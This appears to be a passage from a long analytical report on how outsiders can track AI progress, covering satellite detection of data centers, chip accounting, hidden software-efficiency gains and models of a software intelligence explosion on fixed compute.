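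Data centers take so long to build that outsiders usually get plenty of warning. Google began clearing land at Omaha in November 2021, more than two years before the first building opened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well satellite images show construction progress at two sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on it.

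The first site was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center. Satellite images showed construction yards there in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. Khazna said in its October announcement that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before confirmed it.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the building's steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In 2024 the company had promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

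The second site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips. Gas turbines on the site supplied part of the electricity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, permits covered 15 temporary turbines, but an environmental group commissioned a flight to check, and aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

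Counting turbines requires no model of how a data center works, and the people who hired the aircraft already knew the address. The same analyst had more trouble estimating power at Colossus. The local utility had published a map showing a planned 150-megawatt substation. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size, which suggested another 150 megawatts, matching the utility's plans. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure for the whole site was 300. Comparing one substation with another of known capacity gave a better estimate than counting fans.

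The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operation. Builders change a large area of land over many months, and even free images with ten-metre pixels can show much of this. Afterwards, there may be little to see except cars in the car park, so Epoch AI also has to make assumptions about when a building opened. It dated the opening of the first Omaha building to April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five, but the building would have looked the same if the chips had arrived late.

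Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that it is hard to tell from satellite images how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot show the chips, but defends their use for checking visible construction and roughly estimating capacity. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about the chips, since Epoch AI has to get the type from sales records. They were too pessimistic about power, at least if a margin of 40 percent is good enough. But fans show how much power a site could use, and the owner may be using much less.

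Thermal images could narrow this gap, because running computers give off heat. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can record heat in patches 3.5 metres across. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's images can show a data center starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. SatVu sells these images to investors, so the claim needs independent testing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image that recorded the heat from a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows that the basic idea works, but also that heat alone does not identify AI, since Bitcoin machines give off heat too.

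### How small a site can go unnoticed

Most of these methods depend on a site being large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that.

A 10-megawatt data center fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it typically needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that would be unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a data center has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At a tenth of a megawatt, ordinary air-conditioning units are enough, and nothing outside distinguishes the building from its neighbours.

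A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock, and so do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. The local utility would see a steady 10-megawatt load in its records, but couldn't tell from that alone that the customer was doing AI.

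The 10-megawatt level also has a little experimental support. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test cannot show whether detection starts to fail at 10 megawatts, at 5 or somewhere else.

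Koopmanschap and Barten note that their threshold rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they think even a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

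Their confidence about larger sites seems to conflict with the view of an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, who doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centers in images without knowing where to look. Part of the difference is that recognising a data center is easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a program recognises every data center but also wrongly flags 1% of other buildings. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, it would produce about 1,000 false leads. For comparison, Heim and Pilz estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Analysts would need other evidence to shorten the list. Baker and colleagues suggest the records of companies that supply specialised data center components, and expect satellite images to help most when combined with inspections.

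Most of the real data centers on such a list would have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80 percent of the electricity in data centers. They also calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little power to reveal a secret site. Sites of this size could matter because developers can already train a single model across several data centers.

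A site just small enough to escape notice is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI expected xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so 10,000 would be less than 1 percent of that. But the amount of compute that fits under a 10-megawatt limit grows every year as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts would run about 14,000 H100-equivalents at the compute per megawatt Epoch AI gives for the newest finished building at Omaha, and about 50,000 at the level it projects for the fifth building in 2028.

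### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can put an upper limit on hidden compute without knowing where to look, because a hidden data center cannot contain more chips than have been made and not accounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a total of 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies, another 1.1 million had gone to China, and 3.4 million had gone to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the last group could also be traced, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

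This limit is fairly loose, since a million chips would fill a data center on the scale of the largest in the world. It also comes from subtraction, so if the figure of 20.2 million were only 5 percent too low, the number of missing chips would double.

The total is based mostly on chip makers' reported revenue. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running, so at any time some are in factories, warehouses or unfinished buildings. The researchers also have to estimate separately how many Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China despite American export controls, which adds further uncertainty.

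More seriously, the limit applies only to chips without a known owner. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If one of them built a secret data center, its chips would probably already be counted under the company's name, and the ownership figures do not show where chips are. To detect the site, an analyst would have to compare everything the company owns with the capacity of all its known sites. Because only 46 percent of the world's compute has been matched to a place, that comparison would usually leave a large amount of compute unaccounted for, for innocent reasons.

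Analysts know who owns most of the world's AI chips, but they can locate only about half of the compute. Counting chips is therefore a better way to rule out a huge secret project by an unknown buyer than a modest one by a leading AI company.

### Users, uses and efficiency

Outsiders often do not know who is using a data center, even when they have estimated its size correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI has dated each stage of construction at Omaha, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google also needs chips for search and advertising, and rents others to cloud customers.

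The uncertainty remains large when analysts estimate a whole company's computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often estimates from power capacity or spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, other products and cloud customers, so better photographs of its buildings would hardly narrow it.

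The purpose of the work is just as hard to see, since a company could switch half of a site from serving customers to doing research overnight without changing the cooling equipment.

Outsiders also cannot see how well the company uses its chips. An H100-equivalent measures peak speed, as listed in manufacturers' data sheets, and real work never reaches that speed. Companies generally do not publish their actual rates, but Scher and Thiergart use 40 percent of the peak for training and 20 percent for inference as plausible examples. If engineers raised the rate from 30 to 40 percent, they would get a third more computation from the same chips, and the only trace outside might be a little extra heat. A better training method, run on the same chips for the same time, would leave no trace outside.

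## Why equal computing power can hide unequal progress

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same computation to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives this example in a February 2026 review of software progress. An observer who knew only each model's training compute would have rated them as equal.

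A common way to describe the difference is

E = A × C

where C is physical compute, A is software efficiency and E is effective compute. Analysts set A to 1 for the software of some reference year, so A is 3 once the same capability takes a third of the compute. Ho calculates that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Over five years, that means A rose somewhere between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold.

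Satellite images, power meters and chip sales provide evidence only about computing power (C), not about how efficiently algorithms use it (A). Analysts need A to estimate AI progress from computing power, just as they needed the ratio of electricity to enriched uranium to estimate the output of Soviet plants from their power use. But AI companies keep A secret, and it changes much faster than that ratio did.

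The yearly growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 study in which algorithmic efficiency improved two- to sixfold a year. Effective compute would then grow 10- to 30-fold a year, but outsiders can observe only the fivefold growth in training compute.

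### How fast software improves

Researchers outside the companies have to infer A from models whose capability, release date and training compute are roughly known. One method is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a few models qualify, so the slope can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

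The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. The score rises with the logarithm of training compute, at a rate *k*, and also rises each year by an amount Δ*b* as software improves. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

*e*^(Δ*b*/*k*)

For the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* was 0.18 and Δ*b* was 0.30, which gives a gain of about fivefold a year. The result is sensitive to *k*. If *k* had been 0.12, the same yearly improvement would have implied a twelvefold gain, because compute would have accounted for less of the progress and software for more.

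Ho's review collects estimates made in both ways. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated progress at threefold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. The *Rosetta Stone* method gives about sixfold, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This guess includes improvements after the main training run, which most published estimates largely miss because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use at that stage.

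Some of the statistical models, including the one in the 2024 paper, assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this could badly bias the paper's result, and Ho accepts that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. The assumption also prevents the models from detecting differences in software quality between companies, which are what an outside observer would most like to find.

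Other estimates agree less closely than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, all between about three- and fourfold a year. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a set standard halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed "maybe ~4x/year". The third estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the cost of running models on benchmarks. A company could make a model three times cheaper to run without making its successor any cheaper to train, so this figure only weakly supports the other two.

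The highest estimates measure how quickly others can match something a company has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute used so far to reach each level of capability, and finds that it falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A comment on the LessWrong version of the article attributes this mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient software. Later models looked like a huge improvement because these two were so inefficient. That makes 60-fold a poor estimate of how fast the leading company's own software improves, though it may be a fair estimate of how fast a follower's compute needs fall.

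All these estimates cover models that have already been published, and the pace may have risen since. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase.

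If overall progress has doubled in pace while compute has kept growing at the same rate, software progress must have more than doubled in pace. Suppose software (A) and compute (C) had each been growing threefold a year, so that their product (E) grew ninefold. At twice the pace, E would grow ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year. Compute would still contribute a factor of 3, so software would have to contribute a factor of 27, which used to take three years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates on this basis that Anthropic's software may be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

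### Better data and larger training runs

Software that became ten times more efficient every year would be a million times more efficient after six years. Ho points out that about six years separate GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that their designs do not look different enough to account for a factor of a million. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, and some of the rest from a few inventions that work much better in large training runs.

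Millidge (2025) makes the argument about data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen by its developers to improve its test results. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so the change in data appears in the estimates as a pure gain in efficiency.

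Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe raised it 3.7-fold. With both changes together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

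Their result is much lower than the other estimates, partly because they used public data and very small training runs. Patel and Han also doubt that data quality matters as much for large models, which have room to learn from nearly everything. The experiment supports Ho's view that data is important, but it cannot show how much data matters at the leading companies.

Training data could in principle leave a commercial trace, as calcium did at Bitterfeld. Surge AI, which sells such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Ho's review. But AI developers can also have their own models write training data, which requires no supplier.

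The evidence on large training runs comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who trained small models with and without the best-known inventions of the past decade. Most saved less than half of the compute, and the savings were similar at every size they tried. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

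Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the size of training runs in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest 2023 runs in their calculation used about 100,000 times as much compute as their LSTM experiments.

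If they are right, A depends partly on C. A company that adopts a new design and then buys ten times as many chips will measure a bigger efficiency gain than a company that only adopts the design. The measured gain also depends heavily on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models, all with the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

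This makes physical evidence somewhat more useful than the formula implies. When a company greatly expands its data centers, it may also be getting more out of software it already has. A company with a fixed number of chips may improve more slowly than the published rates suggest, because most of those rates come from a period when compute was growing fast.

Davidson (2026) thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with the previous one rather than with a design from 2012. In a made-up example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 software would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of size, it could train a model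 with the 2026 software using only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 software would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. Companies have not published the data needed to check whether the real correction is about this large.

The correction also does little to help an observer compare two companies of the same size. If they have the same chips and the same basic design, they get the same benefit from scale, so any difference in A comes from data or methods that only one of them has.

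### Two companies with identical sites

Suppose two companies each run a 300-megawatt data center with the same chips, and neither adds more. They start with equally good software, but one then makes its software three times as efficient each year and the other ten times. These illustrative rates are both within the range of published estimates, but there is no evidence that any two real companies differ by this much.

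After *t* years, the ratio between their effective compute is (10/3)^*t*.

| Time | Slower company's A | Faster company's A | Gap | Power the slower company would need to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 300 MW |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 405 MW |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 550 MW |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1,000 MW |

By the end of the year, the slower company would need a site more than three times as large to match its rival. If it kept the same site and rate of improvement, it would need another 13 months to reach its rival's year-end level.

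Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between the companies is slightly smaller than that after three months and more than twice that after a year. An observer comparing two sites must allow for errors in both estimates. If those errors are independent, the estimated ratio should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true ratio four times out of five. The gap exceeds that factor in the fifth month.

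Better measurement of power would not help, because perfect meters at both sites would read 300 megawatts all year. Power measurements could even rank the companies in the wrong order. If the slower company had a 600-megawatt site, it would start with twice its rival's effective compute but fall behind during the seventh month, while still drawing twice as much power.

The example leaves out some things that would narrow the gap. Researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and a competitor can often guess a good idea from the product that contains it. A company also has to train a new model before better training software gives it better AI, so its lead in software may take some months to become a lead in capability. But real companies do not start with equally efficient software, and an observer who began watching today would not know the initial ratio between their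 efficiencies, let alone how it was changing.

### How far software alone might go in a year

The example used rates from the recent past, when people did most of the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates what might happen once AI systems can do all of it. It gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year.

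Forethought assumes that AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It also assumes that the company's stock of chips does not grow and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The results of its model depend mainly on the initial speedup, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software.

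Forethought's model assumes that software progress is initially 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. It measures the returns to research effort with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This is the ratio of λ to β in the growth equation of Chan, Winter and colleagues, reduced to account for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Finally, the model assumes that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching a fundamental limit.

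The less extreme result comes mostly from the initial speedup. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so if software improves eight times as fast, overall progress is four times as fast without any new chips. If that speedup held steady for a year, the company would make four years of progress. To make more than ten, it would need software to improve more than 20 times as fast on average. That requires either a very large initial speedup or returns that stay high long enough to keep accelerating progress.

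The evidence for the initial speedup is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the present pace. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. Ho is more sceptical, expecting shortages of compute to hold research back, and gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. Forethought would count that as five years of progress, since it equates each year with a tenfold increase in effective compute. Forethought's probability for the same outcome must lie between 20 and 60 percent.

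Because the model holds C fixed, the whole increase is in A. Three years of progress would raise A a thousandfold, so a 300-megawatt site could do work that would have taken 300,000 megawatts with the original software. Forethought gives about a 40 percent chance that three years of progress would happen in four months. Google needed much longer than that for its first building at Omaha, so a change this fast could be over before a company responding to it could open a new site.

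### Smaller sites for the same capability

Rising efficiency also reduces the physical compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability, since C = E/A.

Suppose training a certain model takes a 300-megawatt site today. At threefold improvement a year, the same model would take 100 megawatts after one year and 33 after two. After a little more than three years, it would take less than 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites may start to miss a data center. At tenfold improvement a year, reaching that level would take about 18 months. Both estimates assume the same chips and training time, and more efficient chips would shorten the wait further.

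For a developer copying what others have already done, the catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold may be the better guide. At those rates, the site would fall below 10 megawatts in 10 to 15 months. The developer may also be able to train its model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho's review cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. A saving that large would reduce a 300-megawatt site to 9 megawatts at once. But distillation requires a larger model that someone has already trained, so it does not help a developer reach a new level of capability first.

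The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability also shrinks. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance on benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and removing the effects of competition, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, performance that only the best models can achieve becomes available on a consumer graphics card within a year. A developer would still need a large site to run thousands of copies of a model as researchers.

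The computing power needed to train an AI may still shrink a great deal. Forethought estimates that a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 operations, and supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, completing 10^29 operations in three months would take about 32 million H100s, while 10^24 would take about 320, which need roughly a third of a megawatt. Nobody knows whether AI software can become as efficient as a human brain, but if it did, the whole training run could fit in a building with ordinary air conditioning.

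The leading companies' data centers should stay visible as long as more compute gives them an advantage. Developers content with a level of capability the leaders passed a year or two earlier are the most likely to disappear from view. If that level is already enough to do AI research or cause serious harm, the absence of a large data center is poor evidence that a developer has not reached it.

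## Whether faster research needs more computing power

A company can switch to a better training method without adding chips, but its researchers have to discover the method first. If that takes large experiments, a company that wants to speed up its research will run short of chips and have to build more data centers. Outsiders could then see the construction even if the research stayed hidden.

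This is the strongest argument that AI acceleration would be visible. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, that the important experiments need a lot of compute, and that AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of compute by being numerous or clever. If so, a company cannot keep accelerating for long without new data centers. Outsiders would still have to distinguish those data centers from the ones AI companies are building anyway.

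### How much compute a discovery takes

Few people dispute that AI research depends on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

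However, the experiments behind a discovery can be small. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute went into developing them. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, which need roughly 8 kilowatts. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and nobody had to train a whole model to check them.

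Even "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used just one machine with eight older chips to train all its models. Barnett estimates the total at 4 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that many in about 28 hours.

These figures underestimate the computation the research used, because papers usually leave out failed experiments, other people often do the large-scale testing later, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. Among inventions that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical invention of 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is a lot for a university, but it would draw only about a megawatt, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect a data center.

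### Gains that depend on scale

Counting inventions treats them all as equally valuable. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the few most valuable ones are also the hardest to find on small machines. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago divided improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent improvements help models of any size, while compute-dependent ones help large models a great deal but do little for small models and may make them worse.

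The team reviewed successive models in families such as GPT and LLaMA, then tested some of the improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent improvements together were equivalent to having 3.5 times more compute. The team relied on earlier research for its estimate that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the total historical gain.

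The experiment supports only part of this, because the team tested one model size and relied on the literature for larger ones. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the 99 percent figure depends heavily on one invention.

An invention that works best in large models can also be discovered in small ones. The transformer's inventors did this, and their design already had a large advantage at the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Researchers who see an advantage grow across several small models can guess that it will keep growing. DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with Josephson's view. American export controls limited the company's access to chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 with less than a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Yet by Barnett's count, DeepSeek had itself developed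 5 of the 17 innovations listed for the model.

Josephson's reply to such cases is that an experiment the leading companies call small can now use hundreds of H100s. Such experiments are probably large enough to reveal compute-dependent advances without many full-sized runs, but they are too expensive for a university or a startup. Josephson's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that leading companies have an advantage over everyone else than for the claim that they need to build more computing capacity.

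Compute may also limit the use of a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example, in which a model's capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it any further achieves nothing until the company can do larger training runs. They add that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing and those were the ones worth looking for. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

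### Trading labor for compute

Suppose every experiment takes one researcher and 1,000 chips for a month. A company with 10 researchers and 10,000 chips can run 10 experiments a month, and hiring another 90 researchers doesn't by itself increase that number. But if the new researchers work out how to get the same information using 500 chips per experiment, the company can run 20 a month.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula for combining compute *K* and labor *L*, here with equal weights, is

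pace of research = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table keeps *K* at 1 and shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied the amount of research labor.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

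If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of research no matter how many AI researchers are added, but if σ is above 1, extra labor always helps.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use over 1 percent more compute per employee, σ is above 1. Their estimate from 27 observations was 2.58, which means that labor can replace compute fairly easily.

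But this assumes that an experiment of a given size stays equally useful as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Better algorithms do not raise this number, because they reduce the computing power needed to train the experiments and the largest models by the same proportion. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to the row of the table in which extra researchers achieve nothing.

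The data are too weak to decide between these results. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it in 2024 as on training. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Yet the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies trade that number against labor. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

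Another estimate comes from a study of American manufacturing, which found a σ of about 0.7 between labor and capital. In the table, this would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that such studies compare factories whose ratio of labor to capital differs by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Based on judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, rather than on measurement, Forethought finds it implausible that the speedup in software progress from even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would be less than tenfold, and thinks the ceiling is most likely above thirtyfold.

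A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the usual amount of compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers to make much more. But losing researchers can hurt more than adding them helps, which weakens the argument. With a σ of 0.71, cutting research labor to a tenth would slow research to about a quarter of its present pace, while unlimited labor would make it less than six times as fast.

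### The case for a feedback loop on fixed chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the most detailed case that software progress could keep accelerating without new chips. It starts with a toy model in which a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

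If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, the company needs 2, then 6, then 18 papers. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. Taken literally, this pattern implies infinitely many doublings within 8 months. Progress speeds up whenever the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, that is, whenever *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

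Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past progress. In image recognition, for which they have the best data, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to between 1 and 4 for language models, to allow for improvements that the image data leave out. But chips became more plentiful over the period studied and may account for some of the progress. Each increase in scale also gave researchers new easy discoveries, which they would not get at a fixed scale. For a company with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both the fizzle and the explosion.

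They do not lower it further because they think AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. With more efficient algorithms, experiments of a given size need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected AI to catch subtle bugs and to stop unpromising experiments early. Work could also shift towards methods that need little training, such as better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software.

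The first of these replies does not work if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but a weaker one against milder versions, because smaller experiments used more compute every year.

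Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train even if the company has plenty of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain, for example, would let it finish training in a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

Chan and colleagues' newer estimates of *r* have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if there were no other obstacles. That holds if labor can easily replace compute. But if σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of the returns counts in Whitfill and Wu's equations. Salaries have made up roughly a third of the cost of developing leading models, so *r* would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loop would die out.

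### Experiments and data from 2026

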